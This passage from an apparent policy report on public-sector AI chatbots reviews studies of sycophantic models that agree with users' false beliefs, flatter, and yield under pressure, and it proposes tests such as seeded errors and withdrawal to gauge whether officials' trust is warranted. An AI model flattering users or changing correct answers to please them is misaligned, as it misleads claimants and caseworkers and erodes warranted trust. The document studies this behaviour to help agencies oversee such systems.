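Another of the study's tests suggests that developers can avoid some of the problem. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the reward model didn't reliably discourage them, but it didn't favour them much either. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which training makes a behaviour more common only if it earns better scores.

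### Tone, speed, personalisation and memory

Flattery is the best-studied feature that can raise trust without improving accuracy, and a human-like manner is another candidate. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the AI's replies to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendly style had no clear effect on how capable people thought the AI was or whether they would use it again, but flattery raised ratings of its integrity less when the reply was also friendly. Noshin and colleagues cite other experiments in which flattery combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, apparently because people found it insincere.

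Training a model to be warm may do more damage than rewording its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Cheng and colleagues changed only the wording of finished replies, so their result doesn't contradict this one. An agency that wants a warmer chatbot should measure its accuracy again after retraining it.

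The evidence that a confident tone increases trust is weaker. In the Claude conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, Sharma and colleagues often found unwarranted precision and emphatic phrases such as "100% certain". But the AI was usually agreeing with the user as well, so the effect of confidence can't be separated from that of agreement. People may plausibly check a confident wrong answer less than a hesitant one, but none of these experiments tested this.

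The GOV.UK Chat research described earlier found that speed made users more satisfied, but it did not test whether they trusted fast answers more or checked them less.

Personalisation may increase trust. In the British trial of personal advice, people followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often when it had their details. Some of that difference may be warranted, since a benefits chatbot with access to a client's records, for example, can take into account that she is 67 even if she doesn't mention it. Personalisation itself produces trust only if people's trust rises by more than the quality of the answers does.

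There is less evidence about memory, meaning a system's record of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect it would make people feel even better understood, but the AI in their study started each conversation afresh. Participants still felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, so memory is not necessary for that feeling to grow.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a danger that personalisation and memory might create together. In their mathematical model, the chance that someone uses an AI assistant is exp(−*γd*²), where *d* is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, and *γ* is how sharply use falls as that distance grows. If *γ* is 1 and *d* is 0.1, the chance is 99%. It stays at 99% even if the person and the assistant have both drifted far from what would serve the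 person well, because the formula doesn't include that second distance. They call this a "trust trap". They assumed, rather than found in data, that use depends only on how closely the assistant's picture matches the person's values, so the model illustrates a possible mechanism without showing that it exists.

### What carries over to benefits and tax

Nearly all the experiments on flattery concern personal problems or matters of opinion. A benefits chatbot has fewer occasions to flatter, because a question about when a form is due gives it little to agree with. This fits Anthropic's finding that about 3% of conversations on legal and government topics had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with more than 9% of those on relationships and lifestyle.

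But people often include their beliefs in a practical question. The woman with the spare house might ask, "I won't owe any tax if I give it to my sister, will I?" A model that tends to agree with users is more likely to answer wrongly when the question is worded this way than when it is worded neutrally.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured this tendency in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by comparing its default behaviour with that of a version they had instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On neutral questions, the two were about equally accurate (54% and 53%). When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the default version ended up right on 59.6% of questions and the accuracy-first version on 81.9%. The two tests used different sets of questions, so their scores can't be compared with each other. But an agency that tested both versions only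 with neutrally worded questions would conclude that they were equally reliable.

A chatbot can also mislead someone by agreeing with them, even if it says nothing false. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often as those helped by a default GPT model, yet the people using the model still became more confident. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to choose examples that suited the user's existing guess over ones that would have conflicted with it. Similarly, a chatbot could correctly tell the woman that her sister owes no income tax on the gift, and leave her more certain of her mistake about capital gains tax.

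Officials also give chatbots such openings. A fraud investigator might ask whether a claimant's story looks suspicious, or a police officer might ask for evidence that a group of football fans is violent. A sycophantic adviser could make selective adherence worse by supplying more advice that fits what officials already believe. If an official suspects a family because of a stereotype, she could mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. None of these experiments tested officials, so the effect has not been established, but the risk should be investigated.

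Newer systems may also flatter less. The commercial models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. However, in results published in November 2026, Naveed and Fain still found that the default model agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, when 50% would have been neutral.

### Satisfaction as a measure of success

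Naveed and Fain also had 200 participants discuss topics such as a four-day working week with the default assistant, the accuracy-first version or one of two deliberately flattering versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the default.

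Participants rated the assistants after discussing opinions, while the accuracy scores came from factual questions, so they weren't knowingly preferring wrong answers. The accuracy-first version's manner may also have been off-putting, though it had instructions to be respectful. But an agency that used satisfaction to choose between these assistants would have picked the one that yielded more often under pressure.

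Suppose an agency tries out two chatbots. The first is right 90% of the time and satisfies 65% of users, and the second is right 85% of the time and satisfies 75%. If 100,000 users each ask one question, choosing the second chatbot means 10,000 more satisfied users and 5,000 more wrong answers. The higher satisfaction appears in the monthly report, but many of the wrong answers are never discovered. The losing supplier also has a reason to make its chatbot more agreeable before the next competition.

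A target for repeat use has the same weakness, because flattery made people more inclined to come back. Repeat use can mislead an agency even when the chatbot doesn't flatter, since people also return out of habit or because nobody answers the phone.

Agencies and their partners do use such measures. The British government reports satisfaction and usefulness figures for GOV.UK Chat, and the evaluation of the caseworkers' chatbot in Los Angeles measured whether people would recommend it. Both projects also measured accuracy. The danger of relying on approval alone is greater after launch, because satisfaction scores are collected automatically, while accuracy tests take experts away from other work.

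### When courtesy goes too far

People can reasonably care about more than accuracy. Someone applying for benefits may be ill, frightened or ashamed, and a patient answer is better than a curt one even if the facts are the same. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies, and they argue that removing such replies entirely may be a mistake. Constant praise irritated many other users, who wanted a plain answer.

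Courtesy can also help people get what they are entitled to. Suppose 1,000 eligible people start an application with a chatbot's help. With a curt chatbot that gives 95% of applicants the right advice, 600 people finish, 570 of them with the right advice. With a friendlier one that gives 92% the right advice, 800 finish, 736 of them with the right advice. An agency that looked only at accuracy would choose the curt chatbot, and fewer people would get their money. But the friendlier chatbot would also give wrong advice to 64 of the people who finish, instead of 30, so the agency would need a way to find and correct those mistakes.

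A chatbot goes too far to please a user when it changes the content of its answer. It can gently tell a claimant that he has missed the deadline for an appeal and explain whether any exceptions apply. But if it tells him he has a strong case because that seems to be what he hopes to hear, he may be grateful for the advice and waste months on the appeal before losing it.

Courtesy can also produce unearned trust even when the answers stay the same. If a friendlier manner leads people to check fewer answers, or to accept more of the wrong ones, they are treating friendliness as a sign of accuracy. An agency can't detect this by asking whether people like the chatbot, because they will probably like a friendlier one more either way. A caseworker who returns to a polite chatbot because it is pleasant to use, but still looks up the answers that could cost a client money, has not been misled.

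## Tests that tell warranted trust from habit and cultivated dependence

A caseworker who enjoys a chatbot's politeness but still checks the answers where a mistake would matter most can leave much the same usage log as a colleague whom the politeness has misled. To tell them apart, an agency has to change something and watch what each of them does, because ordinary work could take years to reveal the difference. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a "calibration debt" that builds up when a run of satisfactory answers raises people's reliance faster than the evidence warrants, and serious failures are too rare to bring it back down. The paper proposes this as a way of thinking about the problem and does not measure it, but the idea fits the earlier calculation of how seldom users see an adviser's mistakes.

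An agency can run six tests of this kind, each changing one thing and holding the rest steady. Most should use closed cases for which experts have already confirmed the right answer, so that nobody's benefits depend on the results.

### Changing the adviser's accuracy

If trust is warranted only when an adviser's trustworthiness causes it, researchers can test for warranted trust by changing the trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, changing how good the model is, and measuring their trust again. Researchers can make the model worse, improve it or replace it with one that is always right. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

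Suppose 60 caseworkers each answer 80 questions from closed cases with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. After 40 questions, the chatbot's accuracy falls to 70% for 30 of the caseworkers, while its speed, tone and appearance and the difficulty of the questions stay the same. The other 30 keep the 90% version as a comparison, because people may check less as they get tired, whatever the chatbot does.

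A caseworker whose trust in a chatbot is warranted should check its answers more after seeing it make a few mistakes. One who follows it from habit will carry on as before, and so will one who uses it for convenience, at least until its mistakes take up some of her time.

The agency should count how often caseworkers open the manual as well as how often they accept an answer. A caseworker who knows the rules well will reject more answers when more are wrong, even if her general opinion of the chatbot hasn't changed.

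Users also need a fair chance to notice the change. If a caseworker checks only five of the 40 answers from the 70% version, she has about a 17% chance of finding no mistakes. Showing her the right answer after each case solves this problem. The Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from poor ones, but they weren't shown the right answers, and they might have reacted to the mistakes if they had known about them.

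If caseworkers don't react, the agency can tell them that the chatbot has become unreliable on medical costs and give them another 20 questions. Those who now check more probably hadn't noticed the errors before. Those who still don't check may be acting from habit, though some may not believe the announcement. Outcome devaluation experiments have the same problem.

The test must also use a task that matters. Jacovi and colleagues argue that because trust involves risk, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing useful.

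### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the agency places among an adviser's outputs to see whether the user catches it. The adviser's manner and the effort of checking stay the same. If a caseworker catches 24 of 30 seeded errors (80%), the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%, so she might miss as few as one error in ten or more than one in three. Catching 96 of 120 would narrow the interval to 72% to 86%.

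Airports have done something similar for a quarter of a century. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce Threat Image Projection, which adds fake images of guns and other weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records how screeners respond. The Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes how the agency, which employs US airport screeners, uses the results to evaluate individual screeners and shape their training.

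The largest published check on this method covers 728 screeners at a European airport, who saw about 1.2 million fictional items over four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who caught more of the fictional items also caught more of the real ones. On average, screeners passed 79% of covert tests. Starting from that rate, a score one standard deviation higher went with a pass rate of about 85%.

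About 100 fictional items per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker screeners, but only when the average screener caught fewer than 90% of the items. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which required 159 to 324 items per person, depending on the period. If caseworkers are similar, 30 seeded errors each would be too few to rank them even roughly, let alone to discipline anyone, but a whole team's pooled results would still be informative.

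A high catch rate can also mislead, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the share of bags on which screeners raised an alarm when no fictional item was present ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms were justified, but the range suggests that screeners differ greatly in how readily they raise one. The agency therefore needs sound answers in the test too, and a measure that uses both. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend the sensitivity index from signal detection theory:

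*d′* = *z*(share of errors flagged) − *z*(share of sound answers flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose two caseworkers each flag 80% of the errors, but one also flags 5% of the sound answers and the other flags 40%. Their scores are about 2.5 and 1.1. Over 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, both would flag 80 mistakes, but the first would also query 45 correct answers and the second 360.

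Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, suggests pairing each flawed case with a sound one that differs in a single fact. Lavinda designed the method to test an AI's judgement of chemistry results, but it also suits caseworkers well. For example, a chatbot could tell two clients without disabilities, identical except that one is 67 and the other 47, that the cost of medical transport is deductible, which is correct only for the older client. A caseworker who rejects only the younger client's answer has spotted the mistake, while one who rejects both is just suspicious. Lavinda also scores detection and correction separately, because in one case the AI recognised that a unit was wrong but still kept the wrong conclusion. A caseworker might likewise notice that a deduction is wrong and then work out the wrong amount.

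People who trust an AI adviser out of convenience or habit are likely to miss many of the errors that an agency plants in its advice, especially errors that take effort to find. But someone with warranted trust in a very accurate adviser may miss them too, because she sensibly checks little. To allow for this, the agency can plant some errors that would cost a client £5 and others that would cost £1,000, since missing the expensive ones is harder to excuse.

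Seeding also makes the adviser less accurate. If a chatbot is normally right 95% of the time and the agency plants errors in another 5% of its answers, the user sees correct answers only about 90% of the time and may reasonably trust the chatbot less. The airport system avoids this by immediately telling screeners when an item was fictional. A caseworker who gets the same message knows not to count that mistake against the chatbot.

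### Changing the effort of checking

The agency can vary how easy it is to check the chatbot's answers while keeping their accuracy the same. For instance, it might give half of the caseworkers a link to the exact paragraph of the manual and leave the rest to search for it. Caseworkers who rely on the chatbot for convenience should check far more often when they have the link, while those who follow it from habit may not use the link at all.

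This test is easy to misread, because people who weigh the costs and benefits of checking will also check less when it takes more effort. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and a check finds 80% of errors. A check is then worth £4 when an error would cost the claimant £100, and £40 when it would cost £1,000. If a check costs £2 of the caseworker's time with the link and £10 without it, a caseworker who gives full weight to the claimant's loss will check both kinds of case with the link, but only the £1,000 cases without it. A colleague who stops checking both kinds when the link is removed is responding almost entirely to effort.

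The test should therefore vary the stakes as well as the effort. Caseworkers also need to know the stakes, because someone who doesn't know that an answer is worth £1,000 can't take that into account. Opening a link doesn't prove that a caseworker read the page. Caseworkers may also take a prominent new link as a sign that the agency doubts the chatbot. Leaving the link in place for a few weeks before counting clicks would reduce the novelty.

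The agency can test how much citizens rely on a chatbot for convenience by making an alternative easier to use. Suppose it randomly offers half of 1,000 people with a tax question a phone call within five minutes, while the other half face the usual long wait. If 80% of those facing the wait use the chatbot but only 35% of those offered the call do, the wait accounts for 45 percentage points of its use. The other 35% prefer the chatbot even when they can get a call quickly, but they may do so for speed or privacy, so their preference doesn't show that their trust is warranted.

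### Taking the adviser away

In a withdrawal test, an agency removes the AI adviser for a time and measures how well staff do the work without it. The cases should be as difficult as before, and staff should keep their other sources of help. The South Korean diary study asked people how they coped without language models, but an agency needs to know how many answers its staff get right and how long they take.

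Comparing staff with their own earlier results can mislead, because the rules or the mix of clients may have changed. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out a better comparison. They would randomly assign some people to have the adviser throughout, some never to have it, some to receive it at different times and some to lose it at different times. Imagine these results in the twelfth week:

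| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Has never had the adviser | 60% |
| Receives it for the first time | 75% |
| Has had it throughout and still has it | 70% |
| Has had it until now and loses it | 54% |

The adviser's immediate effect is a gain of 15 percentage points. Repeated use reduces that gain by five points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect, leaving an overall gain of ten. The "skilling effect" is the difference in performance between people who have just lost the adviser and those who never had it, and here it is a loss of six points. A negative skilling effect suggests that using the adviser has made people worse at working alone. The habituation effect is harder to interpret, because people may have come to follow the adviser too readily or grown tired of it and begun to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

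Gan and Gan explain why this test matters more when the adviser is very good. They model an organisation whose staff check work with an automated checker. In their simulation, a better checker raises the share of errors found from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. But the organisation then sees little reason to pay for practice, so when the checker fails, staff find only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in an organisation with the weaker checker. These figures come from a model, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is.

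A plan to retrain staff after a failure wouldn't solve this, because training takes time. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps four periods after the failure. The organisation must start with about 37% more skill than its minimum (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37) to avoid falling below it before the training takes effect. An agency could estimate its own rate of skill loss by repeating the unaided test at intervals and recording how much practice staff had in between.

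Withdrawing the AI adviser for a short time can make people look more dependent than they are, because they may be clumsy on the first morning and fine by the third day. It can also hide dependence if they put hard tasks off until the adviser returns, as some of the South Korean participants did, so the agency should choose which cases they handle during the test. It should also decide beforehand what counts as acceptable work, because someone who is 20% slower but just as accurate may not be dependent.

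Testing how well caseworkers do without their chatbots shows whether they depend on the chatbots, but not whether their trust is warranted. A caseworker who relies on a carefully audited chatbot might do as badly without it as one who was won over by a chatbot's flattery.

### Changing the adviser's manner

The agency can test whether flattery, friendliness or speed produces trust by changing one of them while keeping the content of the answers the same. It should rewrite finished answers, because retraining a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. A more pleasing version of the same answers should raise cultivated trust but leave warranted trust unchanged. Jacovi and colleagues mention a study in which a tool's interface could increase doctors' confidence in the tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

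The best evidence is how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose caseworkers accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from a plain chatbot, and 90% and 45% from a friendly one. The same index as before, now applied to accepting answers, is almost the same for both (1.37 for the plain chatbot and 1.41 for the friendly one). So friendliness has made caseworkers more likely to agree but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

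Whether this harms claimants depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If it is right 90% of the time, in every 100 answers caseworkers accept nine more right ones and one or two more wrong ones from the friendly version. Claimants might well be better off if the caseworkers had previously been too suspicious. But the extra trust comes from the chatbot's friendliness rather than its accuracy, so it would be just as high if the chatbot got worse.

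Tests of speed need more care, because a faster answer is a good reason to use a chatbot more often. Only a fall in checking, or a rise in the share of wrong answers people accept, would suggest that they take speed as a sign of accuracy. A change of style can also alter the content by accident, for example when a friendlier version moves a warning from the first line to the last.

### Telling people what produces their trust

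The last test comes from the moral philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in the 1980s that philosophers had paid too much attention to agreements between equals and too little to trust between people with unequal power. One of her examples is a traditional marriage in which the husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. He may count on her love for the children, or on her fear that he will withdraw his money. She may be hiding that she is raising their daughters to dislike men. As Piper explains in *Baier's Hume*, Baier considered such a relationship morally rotten if it survived only through threats or concealment, and morally decent if it could survive each person knowing what the other relies on.

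Baier reasons that only some motives withstand exposure. If each parent learns that the other is counting on their love for the children, the relationship will probably grow stronger. If the wife learns that her husband is counting on her fear, she has a reason to look for a way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often can't gather the information the test requires without ceasing to trust.

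Trusting a machine differs from trusting a person in several ways. In her 1991 Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier said that trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability, even the kind one might find in "a well-programmed robot". In her view, trusting someone means letting them decide how best to look after something one cares about. She might therefore have said that people rely on a chatbot rather than trust it. A chatbot also has no fears to exploit and no secret interest in keeping its users.

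The agency that runs the chatbot and its supplier both have interests. They choose its tone, may know its error rate, and rely on something to keep people using it, such as correct answers or users' ignorance of the error rate. The test is then whether users would still trust the chatbot if they knew what the agency and supplier were relying on. An agency has much more to fear from telling them if it relies on their ignorance than if it relies on correct answers.

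An agency could use volunteers and invented cases to test whether a chatbot's friendly style produces some of people's trust in it. One group would read a true statement, such as "We chose this friendly style because it brings people back. It does not make the answers more accurate." A second group would read an equally long note about opening hours. Both groups would then use the same chatbot. If the first group checks more and accepts fewer wrong answers, the friendly style was probably producing some of the trust. If an independent audit had found 93% of answers correct, a third group could be told so, and their trust should survive this and might grow.

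A disclosure test can mislead, because any admission may make people suspicious of good answers or lead them to admire the agency's honesty and trust the chatbot more. Knowing about an influence also may not remove it. In the flattery experiments, for example, labelling a reply as AI-written did not weaken the effect of its flattery. People who use a chatbot for convenience will pass the test easily, because they already know why they use it.

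Baier's test was a moral one, but the version here mainly provides evidence about why people rely on an adviser. Passing it does not show that the adviser is accurate. Piper reports that Baier thought trust could go wrong when people check constantly, or when they refuse to check for fear of giving offence. The second problem does not arise with a chatbot, because checking its answers against the manual cannot offend it.

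### What the six tests can separate

The table gives the result each cause would produce alone. Most people's trust has several causes, so real results will be less tidy. The last column describes people who cannot manage without the adviser, whatever they think of it.

| Test | Warranted trust | Convenience | Habit | Cultivated trust | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the accuracy and show the mistakes | Checks more | Little change until mistakes cost time | Little change | Small or slow change | May have to go on using it |
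| Seed errors | Catches most costly ones | Misses those that take effort | Misses many | Misses more in pleasing answers | Misses those beyond her skill |
| Make checking easier | Checks more where it is worthwhile | Checks much more | Little change | Little change | Improves only if she can use the source |
| Withdraw the adviser | Copes if in practice | Slower | Slower, with false starts | Copes if in practice | Much worse |
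| Make it more pleasing | No change | No change, unless it is faster | No change | Accepts more, right or wrong | No change |
| Disclose what sustains use | Survives | Survives | Use continues | Falls | Use continues |

In every row, at least two causes give similar results, so a single test can't identify the cause. For example, habit and cultivated trust look much alike when checking becomes easier, but only cultivated trust should respond to a change of tone.

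### A caseworker and a taxpayer

Suppose Elena, a caseworker, has used a benefits chatbot for three years. Her agency tests her on closed cases and shows her the right answer after each one. When the chatbot's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, she still opens the manual for only seven of 40 answers, compared with six before. She catches 12 of 30 seeded errors (40%, interval 25% to 58%). Neither a direct link to the manual nor a flattering version of the chatbot makes a difference. Without the chatbot, she takes a third longer but gets 85% of cases right, which her agency considers acceptable.

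Habit is the best explanation for Elena's results. She isn't dependent, since she can do the work, and flattery doesn't seem to affect her. Convenience is less likely because she ignored an easy way to check. But she might believe that her manager expects her to follow the chatbot, like the Polish clerks who feared trouble if they went against the computer's result. The agency could tell her explicitly that she is free to disagree, then repeat the accuracy test. If she checks more, the problem was her instructions.

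Frank, a taxpayer, asks a government chatbot about three questions a year, so his ordinary use would reveal almost nothing about his trust in it. He volunteers for an afternoon of invented tax problems. He checks far more answers after the chatbot gets worse and he sees its mistakes, which suggests that his trust is at least partly warranted. But he accepts five of six wrong answers from a friendly version and two of six from a plain one. When he reads why the agency chose the friendly style, he becomes more careful. Without the chatbot, he gets eight of 20 questions right on his own and 17 with a quick phone call to an adviser.

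Frank's trust seems partly warranted and partly cultivated. He needs help, though not necessarily from a chatbot, and he never knew much about tax, so he hasn't lost a skill. These conclusions are less certain than those about Elena. The gap between five of six and two of six could easily be chance, so the agency would need to test a few hundred volunteers to learn whether friendliness has this effect on people in general. For citizens, the tests are better for diagnosing problems with a service than for judging one person's trust.

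### Invented cases, watched staff and repeated use

The strongest ethical objection to planting errors in live cases is that claimants could get false advice. If an agency planted 1,000 errors and its system for removing them failed 1% of the time, ten claimants would get advice that the agency knew was wrong. Closed and invented cases avoid this, but nobody can lose anything in them, so there may be no real trust to measure. Small payments for correct answers would restore some of the risk, though hardly as much as a real case would.

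The accuracy test can be run more safely in a live service by raising the adviser's accuracy instead of lowering it. When an agency is already replacing its model with a better one, it could give the new model to half of its staff a month early and see whether they come to rely on it more than their colleagues rely on the old one. This would show whether trust can rise with accuracy, but not whether trust would fall if accuracy fell, which matters more for preventing harm.

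People may also behave better when they know someone is watching. The screeners at the European airport knew that the system recorded their performance, and they caught a larger share of fictional items than of real ones in covert tests. The fictional items may also have been easier, since screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. The Federal Aviation Administration planned an early test of this problem, which Monichetti and Snyder (2000) describe in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* of the system. An agency could compare its staff's results on seeded errors with an audit of mistakes they missed in ordinary work. If they catch 80% of seeded errors but only 50% of natural ones, the test overstates how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

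Tests with seeded errors also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to seed, as Gan and Gan point out. A caseworker might catch every wrong sum but never notice a missing exception. The agency should seed mistakes that the adviser has actually made, and replace them regularly. At the European airport, scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved, came to recognise the images, or both.

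Finally, people's reliance changes with use, so a test in the first week may be a poor guide to reliance in the second year. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. In a common design, each person sees the advice in some cases and not in others, chosen at random. Their decisions without advice may then reflect what they have learned or forgotten through using it, which can bias the comparison. Staggering when people start and stop receiving advice avoids this bias but requires more participants, so a small agency may have to join with others or settle for repeating a simpler test every few months.

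### Who has run these tests

Airport security has by far the longest record of using seeded errors, but screeners mostly interpret the X-ray images themselves, so the test measures vigilance and only indirectly measures whether people can resist bad advice. Nuclear power comes closer to regularly testing unaided skill. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require licensed reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. Aviation also has rules on recent practice, but government auditors found in 2016 that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew manually.

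Public bodies that use or study AI advisers have run parts of the other tests. The Colorado child protection trial measured what a risk score added to the teams' work. Because the same teams handled cases with and without the score, the trial could not show how they would have done without ever having used it. Allegheny County's technical fault in effect changed accuracy by accident. Britain's Government Digital Service tested faster answers from GOV.UK Chat, and the UK AI Security Institute varied whether a chatbot had people's personal details, but neither reported how often people accepted wrong answers.

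There seems to be no published example of a benefits, tax or child protection agency seeding errors into an AI adviser's answers to test its own staff, or withdrawing the adviser to measure what they can still do. Baier's test appears to be untried in this setting. Agencies could reasonably start with seeded errors, because that test would take little staff time. The Los Angeles caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question, so 30 wrong answers and 30 sound ones would take each person less than 40 minutes. Staff who stopped to check the manual would need longer, but the agency would then know that they check the adviser's answers.

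## What brings reliance closer to accuracy

To bring reliance closer to accuracy, a measure has to change which answers people accept, not just how many. Suppose a test with deliberately planted errors shows that a team accepts 80% of a chatbot's right answers and half of its wrong ones. The easiest response is to send a stern email about checking. If the email lowers both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, then for every 100 answers the team will reject one more wrong answer and nine more right ones. That would be a bad trade for the Los Angeles caseworkers, whose accuracy levelled off partly because they already rejected so much good advice.

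### Why explanations can backfire

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people seldom examine each explanation for bad reasoning, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of the system's competence. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression, even if the explanation is wrong.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 Americans answered yes-or-no questions with a language model's help. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. They varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

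| The model's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, so they can raise average accuracy if the model is usually right. On these figures, people given only explanations would be more accurate than people given only links whenever the model was right more than about 75% of the time, assuming the model's overall accuracy didn't affect how people responded to each answer. An agency that looked only at average accuracy might therefore choose explanations, and its staff would accept more of the chatbot's mistakes.

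Explanations help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice in harder mazes, where checking saved a lot of effort, but had no effect in easy ones. They also helped more when they were easier to understand, and people relied less on wrong advice when a right answer paid more.

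Even a bad explanation can be useful if it is easy to check. One answer in the 2025 experiment was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants did better when the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction like this. Similarly, a caseworker can check "deductible because the client is over sixty" against the date of birth on her screen, but she can hardly check a paragraph about how a model weighs household features.

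In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for largely giving up on after-the-fact explanations of opaque models for users. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that may not match what the first one computed. Afroogh and colleagues would prefer that experts verify the system's outputs, though they accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

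### Links, quotations and a court assistant

In the same experiment, links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although participants opened them in only about 28% of tasks. When there was also an explanation, they opened links less often and accepted nearly as many wrong answers as they did with neither links nor an explanation. When the answer was wrong, participants with only links spent an average of 1.4 minutes per question, compared with 0.9 minutes for those with neither. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a chatbot that cited irrelevant pages might gain unwarranted trust.

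*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested showing people an AI's evidence without its verdict. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the main comparison covered 280 sentences on which a fact-checking AI was least confident. When participants saw only the fact-checking AI's search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences it had judged correctly and did not change significantly on the others. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further on the sentences it had judged correctly, but fell below that of unaided people on those it had judged incorrectly.

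By a later round, when people had gained practice, the quoted evidence no longer helped. Unaided participants had improved from 75% to 83% on the full set of sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate on the difficult sentences. An agency that tests a tool only on new staff could therefore misjudge how it will affect experienced staff.

Courts do work closer to that of a benefits office. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 granted requests and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment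 and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

Researchers built an assistant that checks a case against seven legal requirements and supports each recommendation with quotations or tables from the file. Sixty-six law students then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (about 94% against 88%) and spent 26% less time on the average requirement. The time savings were statistically significant for five of the seven requirements and ranged from 24% to 34%.

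It is less clear whether the citations helped students recognise bad recommendations. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so a student who copied every recommendation would have gained more than four of the five points. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but their small advantage over the assistant could be due to chance. They also accepted some wrong recommendations where unaided students had been right.

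Students with the assistant did become better at telling defective cases from sound ones. For defects that should block a judgment, they rejected 82% of the defective cases, compared with 73% without the assistant, and accepted 91% of the sound ones, compared with 82%. But only 11 of the reviews involved such a defect, so the difference in rejections is a single case. Copying good recommendations could also produce both improvements. The study had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so the citations' contribution is unknown. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which would be a good opportunity to include such a group.

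### Confidence scores and stated limits

A confidence score could help people decide which answers to check, if they understood it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who didn't agree on what confidence meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

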